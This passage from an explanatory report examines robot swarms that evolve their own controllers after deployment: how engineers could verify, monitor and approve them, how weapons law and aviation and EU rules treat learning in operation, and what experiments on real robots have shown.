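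In the yard, each robot could keep a placeholder for evidence that its current controller stays two metres from people, and fill it with its simulation results. Replacing the controller would invalidate that evidence. If the new controller failed in simulation, the robot would keep the old one or stop.

However, Calinescu and colleagues assume that the system under control already exists and that both it and its requirements are correct. Their adaptation software changes the underwater vehicle's speed setting but not the built-in software that holds that speed. Embodied evolution rewrites the software that drives the robot, so an engineer would also need to argue that this software is correct, which is the hard part. The researchers tried their method on the underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system, neither of which is a swarm.

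### Specifying a system that is expected to change

An automatic check also needs a specification that remains valid as the system changes. The TAS Functionality Node, a project at the University of Bristol within a UK programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, studied "evolving functionality", the ability of a system to change to suit different situations. Its specification team looked for ways to let some properties change while still defining what the system must do, and applied them to swarm robots, soft robots and drones.

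In the yard, such a specification could fix the robots' distance from people and the minimum number of objects per hour, while letting their search paths, speeds and division of labour change freely. Monitoring would then focus on the fixed requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly recommends monitoring suitable measurements at run time, so that an adaptive system does not drift into an untrustworthy state.

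*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) explains why current rules fit such systems badly. Most ways of writing requirements assume that engineers can state them completely before the system goes into use. Industry standards likewise go from requirements through design and testing to deployment. The paper argues that this keeps promising applications, including adaptive swarms, from being deployed, and it calls for standards that allow "continuous certification at runtime".

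They give no method for doing it, and they list specifying emergent behaviour as an open problem. They also expect specifications to change during a system's life, so somebody would have to work out how each change affects earlier evidence. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) cites a literature survey that found no standard tools for formally modelling and verifying self-adaptive systems.

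The Bristol project's verification team, led by Kerstin Eder, combined formal methods, simulation and run-time monitoring. It also studied which design features make systems that change easier to verify. Readable controllers are one such feature.

### What a human approver could do

A person could read the reduced version of an evolved behaviour tree, compare it with the tree it replaces and watch it run in simulation before any robot uses it. With a neural network, the person could still watch the simulation but would learn little from reading the weights.

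The yard's swarm produces 120 new controllers an hour. If an approver needs ten minutes for each, reviewing an hour's worth takes 20 hours. If the robots must wait for a single approver, the swarm can try only six new controllers an hour, the same number as one robot learning alone.

Software could reduce this work by grouping controllers that behave alike. In another of his runs, Jones found eight differently numbered trees in the swarm at the end. Two behaved identically, which left seven distinct trees, and six of those shared one structure and differed only in a few settings. An approver could read that structure once and decide which values to allow for the settings. The trees might still interact unexpectedly, so the approver would also have to examine them together.

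The robots could also evolve controllers in simulation all day and send the best one to the owner each evening. If the owner approved it, all twenty robots would run it the next day. The swarm would then have one known version at a time, which engineers could test, but it would not adapt to anything that happened during the day.

Human approval does not work for robots that cannot communicate with an operator during a mission, such as underwater vehicles like the one in the ENTRUST example. It is also too slow when a controller is already causing harm, such as steering a robot at a person. In these cases the robot has to stop by itself, as the underwater vehicle does after two seconds. A person can decide later whether it should restart, although a robot stopped on the seabed may wait a long time for that decision.

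### The simulator is least reliable in a new environment

If engineers know too little about a site to prepare controllers for it, they can't build an accurate simulator of it either. If they had one, they could design the controllers offline.

Even in a flat, walled arena, the Xpuck researchers failed to anticipate some of the situations their robots would meet. In early work, they evolved controllers in short simulations that always started with the robots bunched together at one end. In longer runs the robots spread out, and when the frisbee went back to the centre, apparently good controllers lost track of it. The researchers fixed this by varying the starting positions. Earlier still, the frisbee would get stuck with robots crowding around it and failing to get behind it, a situation that the simulator represented badly. They dealt with this by moving the frisbee whenever it touched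 an end wall, which is not an option in a real yard.

Jones acknowledges that the system "was not adaptive to changes in the environment". The simulator supplied controllers to the robots but received no information about the arena. If the frisbee had been replaced with a heavier one, every robot would have kept simulating the original.

He suggests a remedy but did not test it. A robot that pushes something heavy moves more slowly than commanded, so it could estimate the weight from the difference. The robots could then agree on a value and update their simulators. This could work for weight or friction, which the simulator already includes, but not for something the designers left out, such as a current on the seabed.

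Scores vary too much by chance for the swarm to raise a reliable alarm quickly by comparing its real score with its simulated one. In Jones's simulations, the score of the same mixture of controllers typically varied by about 0.1 from one trial to the next. The robots would need roughly four or more two-minute trials to notice reliably that they were scoring 0.1 instead of 0.2. They would have to keep the same controllers for at least about eight minutes, but the Xpucks changed theirs every two minutes.

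### A check takes time while other robots change

Suppose robot 7 in the yard has an Xpuck's computer and is checking for a fault that appears, on average, once in 1,000 simulated minutes. It must simulate about 3,000 minutes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. At the Xpucks' speed, this takes a little over two minutes for a swarm of nine. Simulation time is roughly proportional to the number of robots, so a swarm of twenty would take about five minutes.

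The yard's swarm replaces a controller every 30 seconds, so by the time robot 7 finishes, about ten of the other nineteen robots will have new controllers and its result will be out of date. Robot 7 would also need every other robot's current genome to start, but it has only those of the robots it has met.

The robots could take turns, so that none changes while another is checking. If each check takes five minutes, this allows 12 replacements an hour instead of 120, and the robots need some way to agree on whose turn it is. The checks also use energy. Simulation uses so much power that an Xpuck's battery lasted about an hour and a half.

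Mixing controllers may matter less than this suggests. Jones made 100 simulated swarms by picking controllers at random from different runs. These swarms scored only slightly lower than the average their controllers achieved when each ran on all nine robots. But the controllers had all evolved for one task on identical robots, and the score counted only the frisbee's movement. A rare combination that makes robots block an exit might not lower that score.

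### One robot can monitor only part of the swarm

Each robot can check its own speed and its distance from whatever it senses. Requirements for the whole swarm are harder to check. In the failure of the alpha algorithm, robots 1 and 2 are still in contact with each other after robot 3 has lost contact, so their monitors detect nothing wrong. Robot 3's monitor can detect the problem, but robot 3 cannot tell the others.

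Robots can share their observations so that each can estimate the state of the whole swarm. If the rule is that no more than five of the yard's twenty robots may be near the gate, a robot at the gate that receives messages from three others there can't determine whether four robots are present or eight. Messages relayed from further away help, but they may give positions that are a minute old, and a robot may count another twice unless each message carries an identifier. A group that loses radio contact drops out of the estimate, often when monitoring is most needed.

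In the Xpuck arena, tracking cameras served as a central observer and measured how far the frisbee moved. No robot in the swarm could calculate the real score itself, and a swarm in the field usually has no central observer.

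## What governments say about weapons that keep learning after deployment

Ordinary safety rules apply to the robots in the yard. If a swarm carries weapons, the law of war also applies, and governments have discussed learning after deployment mostly in that context. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met under the treaty to draft possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

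Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. Yet international humanitarian law (the law of war) requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. They have to make these judgements before the attack, so they need good evidence of what the weapon will do. Much of that evidence comes from tests, but embodied evolution replaces the tested software.

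The official texts don't mention robots that evolve their own controllers, so an invented example will help show what each text would require. An army sends twenty armed drones to find and destroy enemy radar vehicles in an area ten kilometres square. The drones run the generic loop, and each replaces its controller every ten minutes, like the robots in the yard. During a three-hour flight, the swarm activates 360 new controllers.

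### China's list of unacceptable features

In 2018, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by five features, one of which was evolution. Four years later it used the same features for a narrower purpose. In a working paper for the CCW talks, China (2022) separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones these basic characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
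- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself through interaction with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations".

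The drones learn from their environment, but they would have the fifth characteristic, evolution in China's sense, only if they learned something new and unexpected. A mutation that makes a drone turn more tightly adds no function. But if the swarm began sending one drone ahead as a decoy, so that radar crews switched on their equipment and gave away their positions, this would probably count as evolution if no designer had planned it.

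Even then, the drones would not count as unacceptable. China suggested a ban on weapons that have all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute for the law of war at the US Military Academy, points out that the criteria are cumulative, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the ban. The drones lack the third characteristic because the army can recall them by radio, and the fourth because they look for radar vehicles, so they would escape the ban even if they could evolve without restriction.

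The fourth characteristic alone means the ban adds little, because humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. China's conditions for acceptable weapons would affect the drones more. They require that people always control the weapon and can suspend it at any time. The army would therefore need a reliable link to all twenty drones, and an enemy would try to jam it. But these conditions would apply equally to drones with fixed controllers.

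### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold and develop humanitarian law, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It repeated this call in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits such as allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature. This would allow an attack on a radar vehicle but not on a farmhouse that soldiers have moved into.

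Under this approach, learning matters only if it makes the effects harder to predict. Suppose evolution could change how the drones search, while fixed, well-tested software decided what counts as a radar vehicle. The effects could still change a great deal. If the software mistook a civilian truck for a radar vehicle once in 1,000 encounters, and testers expected the drones to meet 50 trucks per flight, they would expect one mistaken attack every twenty flights. If the swarm then evolved a habit of searching along main roads and met 2,000 trucks per flight, the expected number would rise to two per flight with the same recognition software.

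A filter could keep the drones away from roads that planners had marked in advance. This would make the effects easier to predict, but only for hazards the planners had thought of. The ICRC's approach would not necessarily rule out an evolving weapon, but the army would have to show that it could foresee the effects of every behaviour the swarm might evolve. It almost certainly could not show this for a swarm that evolved freely in an unfamiliar place.

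Russia rejects the need for new bans. In a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing humanitarian law applies fully, that countries should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. This last argument could extend to weapons that keep learning, since a swarm that adapted to the terrain might make fewer mistakes on average than one with brittle fixed rules. But a commander has to judge the likely harm of a particular attack on a village, and can't predict from a good average over many flights what the drones will evolve to do in that attack.

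### What an Article 36 review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

Reviewers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge it by how the army expects to use it, based on its design, test results and instructions. They can also set conditions, such as a ban on its use near towns. The review does not approve individual attacks, so the commander still has to assess each one.

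One review of an artillery shell can serve for decades because new shells behave like the ones reviewed. A weapon that changes itself may stop matching its review. Suppose reviewers approved a drone swarm because its target recognition had an error rate of one in 1,000. If evolution could also alter target recognition, and a mutation raised the rate to one in 50, the approval would rest on tests of software that the drones no longer ran. This is the main argument for a new review, and it does not depend on any special rule for AI. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews already applies the duty of review to weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review.

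No army could review a weapon after every trivial change, so reviewers need to know which changes matter. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve over time, to consider when learning AI tools should trigger a review. Cyber weapons are only a partial guide to an evolving swarm, because a developer who rewrites one knows about the change and can call a lawyer, whereas a drone may activate a mutated controller behind enemy lines without anyone knowing.

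Lawyers cannot review 360 controllers during a flight. The army could stop the evolution before the drones take off, or ask reviewers to assess in advance everything that the evolution could produce. An advance review is plausible for limits that a run-time safety filter can enforce, such as staying inside the ten-kilometre square. It is much harder for target recognition. A filter that could reliably identify radar vehicles would already be the recognition software the drones need, so there would be little reason to evolve that software.

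Countries also disagree about how far the duty to review extends. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the experts in March that Article 36 makes reviews a legal obligation. But the United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol. Ukraine's delegate, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), said that some countries outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. Ukraine regards weapon reviews as an emerging international standard and considers them especially important when people do not fully understand what a new technology can do.

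### American and British rules on testing changed software

The United States allows weapons that learn, but it requires new tests after they change. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Developers must verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software, test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. For the drones, this means testing the whole swarm, because testing one drone would miss effects such as the decoy.

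After the first operational tests, any further change to the system requires more verification and testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, understands this to include changes that come from machine learning. Developers have to repeat earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work, and they should automate this regression testing where they can. They also have to identify any new operating states (modes such as searching, tracking and attacking) and test each new or altered one.

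Under a strict reading, the army would have to repeat the regression tests for each of the 360 controllers. Under a narrower reading, it would have to repeat them only if the list of operating states changed. A mutation that changes the numbers inside a network adds no state to that list, even if the drones now attack much sooner after spotting a vehicle. The strict reading fits the directive's purpose better, since safety features can fail without any new operating state. In practice, the strict reading would prevent the drones from activating new controllers during a mission, when they cannot stage a realistic test against an enemy.

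The directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings fundamentally alter what the officials considered. They could approve a swarm that evolves its controllers during operation, but like an Article 36 reviewer, they would need evidence about what controllers it might evolve.

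British policy is less specific. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) expects AI systems to perform within acceptable limits. People must regularly review those limits and test the systems' reliability, "particularly as AI-enabled systems learn and evolve over time". The policy doesn't forbid learning in service, but it sets no interval for the reviews or tests. A monthly test might be enough for software that learns from a month of new data, but testing the drones before each flight would describe the swarm only for the first few minutes.

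Neither country's rules set a maximum rate at which a weapon may change, but a weapon can comply only if it changes more slowly than its owners can test it. The army could comply by evolving new controllers on the ground between missions and flying each mission with a fixed, tested controller.

### The draft rule on real-time machine learning

In the CCW talks, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS) came closest to addressing embodied evolution directly in the December 2025 draft of its *Rolling text* (2025). Under one provision, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

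The draft does not define mission parameters, but a neighbouring provision lists limits that states should set, including on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon may carry out by itself. If these are the parameters, the drones could evolve new ways of flying and searching, but they could not extend their own search area or add bridges to their target list.

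A controller can also change what a parameter means in practice. The army's instruction may be "radar vehicles", but the drone's neural network determines which objects count as radar vehicles. If a mutation made the network accept trucks with tall aerials, the drones would attack those trucks too, although the written parameter had not changed. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether "types of targets" refers to the instruction or to what the drones attack.

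Two other provisions in the draft would affect the swarm as much. One prohibits the use of a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. This wording is stronger than that of the machine learning provision, which only sets out what states "should" ensure. The other calls for a legal review of any modification that significantly changes the weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

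These are some changes that evolution might make to a drone's controller, and how the draft would probably treat them:

| What the new controller does | Does it change a mission parameter? | Does it need a new legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns more tightly around trees | No | Probably not |
| Searches along main roads instead of open fields | No, if it stays in the area | Yes, if it brings the drones near many more civilians |
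| Attacks after one radar-like reading instead of two | Arguably not | Yes, because it changes how the drone engages targets |
| Continues after the maximum number of attacks | Yes | Yes |

Engineers could rule out the last change by keeping the count of attacks in fixed software outside the genome. The second and third are harder, because an inspector cannot find them by reading a neural network's parameters. Someone has to run the controller on a whole swarm in realistic surroundings to judge how significant the change is. Requiring legal review only for significant changes would therefore save the army some reviews but little testing.

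### How the wording changed in 2026

Delegates discussed that threshold during the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Kingdom preferred "material" to the other proposed words because lawyers who review weapons already use it, and Mozambique agreed that it would be clearer. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair used "material" throughout the revised draft, explaining that terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous. The word is more familiar to reviewers, but it doesn't give a drone or its operator a way to determine which mutations are material.

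Ukraine wanted to keep the provision on modified weapons separate from the one on new weapons, and called it an important safeguard against misuse. Peru also supported keeping it. A general duty to review new weapons might not have applied to the drones, because the army could argue that they were still the same weapon it had already reviewed.

The delegates also disagreed about simulation. Ukraine wanted tests to include simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and Mexico wanted test conditions that reflect the unpredictability of combat. The United Kingdom suggested requiring simulation only when necessary, since other evidence might be enough. Other evidence would be hard to find for an evolving swarm, because live trials can cover a few controllers and only simulation could cover hundreds. But the simulation would have to represent an enemy's behaviour, which is harder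 to model than the frisbee in the Xpuck experiment.

Several delegations wanted to require that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Australia and Singapore asked to add a qualifier such as "adequately". The United Kingdom explained that "traceable" normally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. For the drones, that would require at least a log of every genome, its parents and when a drone activated it.

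The final text dropped all four terms, along with references to design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. Removing traceability took out the wording closest to a duty to keep such logs. Without logs, investigators trying to find out why a drone had hit a civilian truck might recover only the controller that was running at the moment of the crash, or not even that.

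The provision on mission parameters seems to have survived. Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate stated his country's interpretation of the provision, according to a United Nations transcript. In Türkiye's view, it permits autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. That interpretation would let the drones evolve the way they fly and avoid being shot down. But a drone could also protect itself by attacking whatever threatens it. Türkiye also stated that it would carry out legal reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

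The group adopted the non-binding report by consensus. Reuters reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The United States had also resisted the phrase "human control". At the March session it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations objected (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The wording matters for a swarm that evolves, because an operator who launches well-tested drones and hopes that evolution will improve them might be acting in good faith but has little control over what they become.

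### What the November conference decided

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The instrument's contents, including any limit on adaptation after activation, are still undecided. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a United Nations vote the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

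For now, an army that wanted to field the drones would have to comply with existing humanitarian law, its own national rules, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I if its country is a party. No treaty has a provision on machine learning. A lawyer could still argue under existing law that nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of a weapon that rewrites its controllers in flight. The army's best reply would be to show which parts of the swarm cannot change.

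### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators have a similar problem with civil aircraft, and they begin by separating systems that have finished learning from those still learning, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Only a system that has finished learning has one definite version for engineers to test.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency draws the same boundary in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The guidance covers models that learn offline and that developers freeze before approval, and it leaves learning in operation for later. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground with new data and submit the new version as a change.

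If the yard's owner replaced the wheeled robots with drones that carried goods over a town, this approach would not allow the drones to evolve their controllers in flight. It would allow daily updates like those the owner might approve each evening, if the regulator approved each one too. Regulators have postponed learning in flight because their way of approving aircraft depends on a fixed design, not because they have concluded that it can never be safe.

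### Changes that a provider describes in advance

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, takes a more flexible approach. It requires an assessment of systems it classes as high-risk, and a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. Those documents must detail the changes to the system and its performance, and the technical measures that keep it in compliance.

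If the yard's swarm were high-risk, its provider could use the certified region described earlier. The documents would include the interval for each parameter, the proof that the robots always turn away from people, and an explanation of how the software keeps mutations inside the intervals. The robots could then replace their controllers every few minutes without a new assessment. The provider could also use a repertoire of 500 tested controllers, as long as it had documented how the swarm chooses among them.

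Free evolution would fit the Act badly. A provider who wrote only that the controllers would change by crossover and mutation would have described the process without determining the changes, and could say little about the resulting performance. The changes would be even harder to describe in detail with an algorithm like odNEAT, which adds neurons. Limits that engineers set before deployment fit the Act better, though assessors would still have to decide how wide a range of changes a provider may determine in advance.

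The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the army's drones. But a weapons rule could work the same way. Reviewers would approve a range of changes before the flight, and the drones could evolve within that range without another review. This might work for their spacing, speed and search area. For target recognition, engineers would have to prove that every network in the range recognises radar vehicles correctly. That proof would need an exact definition of a radar vehicle in terms of sensor data, which engineers do not have.

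## What evolution on real robots has achieved

Limits, on-board checks and legal reviews are worth the effort only if a swarm that evolves in the field does better than one with a good fixed controller. Researchers have shown several times since 2002 that real robots can evolve working controllers, sometimes within an hour. But the tasks were simple, and few experiments included a fixed controller for comparison. In one that did, the evolving swarm did slightly better than the fixed one, and in another it did slightly worse.

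### Eight robots and a lamp

The oldest result is also the most favourable to evolution. Critics at the time doubted that anyone could evolve controllers on real robots reasonably quickly. They gave an example, which they admitted was exaggerated, in which evolution on one robot took about five years. Watson and colleagues replied that a hundred robots working in parallel would need 18 days.

The researchers built eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, and put them in a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres with a lamp in the middle. The robots had to reach the lamp from any starting point. When one arrived, a built-in routine drove it to a random place at the edge of the pen to start again. Another built-in routine turned robots that got stuck. Evolution could not alter either routine. Electrified metal strips in the floor powered the robots, so runs did not have to stop because of flat batteries.

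The controller's only sensor input indicated which of the robot's two light sensors detected more light. The controller converted this input into motor speeds using four whole numbers between −8 and 7, which allows 16⁴ = 65,536 different controllers. All four numbers started at zero, which left the motors off, and each mutation changed a number by at most one.

Watson and colleagues compared the evolving swarm with two fixed ones, one running random controllers and the other running the best controller they could find by hand. They tested the evolving swarm and the hand-designed controller six times each and the random controllers twice, for 140 minutes per run. Within 20 minutes the evolving robots together were reaching the lamp four times a minute on average, and they eventually overtook the hand-designed controller. In a statistical test, the probability that evolution did better was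 93.5 per cent, just short of the 95 per cent that researchers usually require.

The researchers had designed a controller that made the robot swing left and right on a fairly direct path to the lamp. Many of the evolved robots instead drove in loops, and some approached the lamp in reverse. Looping was probably better because the robots read their light sensors infrequently, a hardware detail that a designer or a simulator can easily miss. A robot on the direct path had to drive slowly, or it would turn too late and miss the lamp, whereas a looping robot could drive faster.

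Hand-tuning is a weak baseline by current standards, though. All 194,481 versions of the simple controller in the offline study mentioned earlier were simulated, so simulating all 65,536 versions of this one would be easy. Trying them all on the eight real robots, at one minute per version on each robot, would take almost six days. Evolution found a good one in a couple of hours, which is an advantage if nobody trusts the simulator.

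But the lamp never moved during these runs, so once the robots had learned to loop, the researchers could have stopped the evolution and copied the best controller to every robot. The experiment therefore supports using real robots to design a controller, though it gives little reason to keep evolving after that.

Watson and colleagues' experiment also illustrates how hard an evolving swarm is to observe. They could count arrivals at the lamp, but their hardware did not let them monitor which robots were passing on their genes.

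In 2003 Usui and Arita gave each robot its own population of controllers to test one after another, and let the robots exchange genomes. The 2018 review by Bredeche and colleagues cites their work as a link between traditional evolutionary robotics, which uses a central algorithm, and embodied evolution.

### Twenty robots with no task

mEDEA, the algorithm that uses no task score, had its test on real robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Bredeche and colleagues used up to 20 e-pucks, small wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across, in an empty arena of 280 by 230 centimetres. They added an object that they called the sun. A camera system tracked the robots and sent each one the sun's direction and distance. Nothing rewarded a robot for going there, but robots that drive to the same place meet each other, and their genomes spread.

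The researchers first had to adapt the algorithm to the arena, and they ran 21 preliminary experiments to explore the settings. They made these changes:

- A robot could meet all 19 others in such a small space, which would have removed the selection. They limited each robot's memory to the first 17 genomes it received.
- Time was short, so they simplified the neural network and started with fairly large mutations.
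- Small swarms can die out. Any robot that stood idle for five lifetimes in a row therefore started again with a random genome.

The number of robots had the largest effect, and increasing it from 9 to 20 completely changed the results. The robots rarely settled on one behaviour when their radio range was 10 centimetres, but did so more often when it was 20 centimetres or more.

Engineers could do this tuning because they had access to the arena. For an unfamiliar site, they would have to guess the number of robots, the radio range and the memory limit beforehand, just as they would have to guess which fixed controller would work.

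The researchers then ran eight experiments of 30 to 45 minutes with similar settings, and moved the sun after about 25 minutes. They analysed one of these in detail, which had 19 robots because one had broken down. In the table, an active robot is one that has a genome to run.

| Time | Active robots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 400 seconds | 14 to 18 | Many robots began to gather near the sun |
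| 400 to 800 seconds | Fell to 8 | The swarm suddenly stopped agreeing on this behaviour |
| 800 to 1,400 seconds | Rose to 19 | Most robots stayed near the sun |
| 1,400 to 2,000 seconds | Fell to 14, then rose to 18 | The researchers moved the sun, and the robots slowly followed it |

The robots recovered after the sun moved because their controllers already headed for the sun, wherever it was. The genes that connected the sun's direction to the robots' steering stayed the same. A fixed controller that followed the sun would have recovered too, so the recovery is not evidence that the robots adapted.

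At 400 seconds, the swarm lost a working behaviour although nothing in the arena had changed, possibly because too few robots were involved. The other seven runs were similar, with different shared behaviours and some periods without any. A swarm with a fixed controller can't lose its behaviour in this way. mEDEA may be especially prone to the problem because its robots choose among received genomes at random. In Watson and colleagues' scheme, high-scoring robots mostly refused incoming genes, and a simulation of that scheme suggested that good controllers would not last without this resistance.

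The e-puck experiment showed that evolution can continue on imperfect hardware. The robots' distance sensors were so poor that the researchers disregarded them. Robots that collided could not exchange genomes until they separated, and the controllers updated only five times a second, often with old information about the sun. Even so, most of the robots stayed active. But the robots had no task, so the experiment couldn't measure whether an evolving swarm would do a job better than one with fixed controllers.

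### Foraging, faults and changing light

By 2018, most work on real robots still used one controller for a simple task such as avoiding obstacles or approaching a light. Semwal and colleagues name one recent exception, in which Heinerman and colleagues had real robots learn to forage.

Silva, Correia and Christensen tested adaptation more directly in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* (2017). Their robots evolved neural networks for two individual tasks and one group task in an hour or less. Some runs started with random controllers and others with controllers from a simulator. The robots also evolved ways to cope when the researchers introduced faults into the motors of several robots at once, and they adjusted to changed task requirements.

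This is better evidence for evolving in the field than the result with the moving sun, because a weak motor can make a previously good controller perform badly. A full comparison would also include a fixed controller designed offline with simulated motor faults, and a stored collection of controllers like Bossens and Tarapore's.

Semwal and colleagues tried harder tasks with LEGO robots in an arena two metres square. In the easiest, a robot had to approach a lamp and avoid the walls. In the next, it also had to push yellow pucks toward the lamp. In the hardest, the researchers switched the lamp on and off, and the robot had to push pucks toward the lamp when it was on and avoid them when it was off.

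They first tried to evolve a single controller for each task, with ten runs per task. On the easiest task, controllers that could approach the lamp and avoid walls appeared only after about 145 trials on average, and they drove in curves instead of straight lines. On the puck task, 400 trials produced some controllers that avoided walls and others that pushed pucks to the lamp, but none that did the whole task. No single controller learned the switching-lamp task either.

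The robots did better when each evolved a collection of small controllers for different sensor readings. In one run of the hardest task on a real robot, the lamp was off for the first 176 trials, on until trial 325 and then off again. The robot evolved controllers for the dark, then others for the light. When the lamp went out again, the robot returned to the controllers it had evolved in the dark and continued to improve them.

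However, this result came mostly from robots learning alone, which is not embodied evolution. One robot learned alone in ten trials per task, while three robots shared controllers in only five trials, all on the hardest task. Semwal and colleagues report "similar results" for those five, so they found no sign that sharing helped. They also used experiments to choose a different value for each task for the setting that divides up the sensor readings. On the harder tasks, the collections had 500 trials and the single controllers had 400, although this probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

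The experiment did not compare the robot with a hand-written program. A designer who knew about the lamp could write a rule to push pucks when it is light and avoid them when it is dark. Nobody had to write that rule for the robot, but somebody still had to write a scoring formula that rewarded pushing in the light and avoiding in the dark, and this formula already contained most of the same knowledge.

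### Sixty-four robots in a crowd

Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these experiments on real robots, described in *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* ("sterically interacting" means that the robots bump into each other). They put small vibrating robots into 3D-printed shells on flexible legs and called the result Morphobots. The shells made the robots about ten times faster.

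The experiment used 64 Morphobots in a round arena 150 centimetres across. A projector lit a spot that covered 6 per cent of the floor, and the robots had to gather in it. The light came straight down and was equally bright throughout the spot, so a robot could not steer toward it. Robots in the dark drove and turned at random and had to stop when they reached the light. The spot could hold only about 50 robots.

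The robots were learning little more than how bright the floor must be before they stop. Each started with random settings, so some stopped in the dark and others drove straight through the light. Each robot's score was its average light reading over time. When two robots came within range, the one with the lower score copied the other's settings. No outside computer chose or distributed the controllers.

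On average over four runs, 26 robots, or about 40 per cent of the swarm, ended up in the light. If the robots had been scattered at random, about four would have landed there. Ben Zion and colleagues also tested a fixed swarm in which every robot already had the right brightness threshold, and they report that the learning swarm did "almost, but not quite as well as" the fixed one. They suggest that about half of the robots started with settings that made them stand in the dark, where they learned very slowly.

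This comparison is stricter than the one from 2002 because the fixed swarm already had the correct light threshold for that room. Ben Zion and colleagues point out that designers would not know the correct threshold for an unknown place. If engineers set it at 100 in the laboratory but the light on site gave a reading of only 80, every fixed robot would treat the lit spot as dark and drive through it, and the learning swarm would easily do better.

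A fixed program could also handle this case. Each robot could record its brightest and darkest readings in the first few minutes, then stop whenever the light was above their midpoint. This program adapts to the site, but engineers can test it in advance because only the threshold changes, and it follows a known rule. Evolving swarms should have to beat a self-calibrating program like this, because a competent designer would use one when a site's brightness is unknown. Evolution is more useful when designers don't know which quantity to calibrate.

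The Morphobots learned as fast as they did because they met often. They were on average more than 16 centimetres apart and could communicate over at most 7 centimetres, so most were out of contact at any moment, but they moved fast enough to keep meeting new neighbours. Ben Zion and colleagues estimate that without the shells that made them faster, the same robots would have needed 100 times longer, which would have made learning impossible.

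A swarm at work would usually be much more spread out. The arena held about 36 robots per square metre, and a 50 by 20 metre yard would need about 36,000 robots to match that density. Bigger, faster robots with longer-range radios don't need to be so close together, but twenty robots in a yard would still meet much less often than 64 Morphobots in a ring. How long a swarm takes to learn in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take on the seabed.

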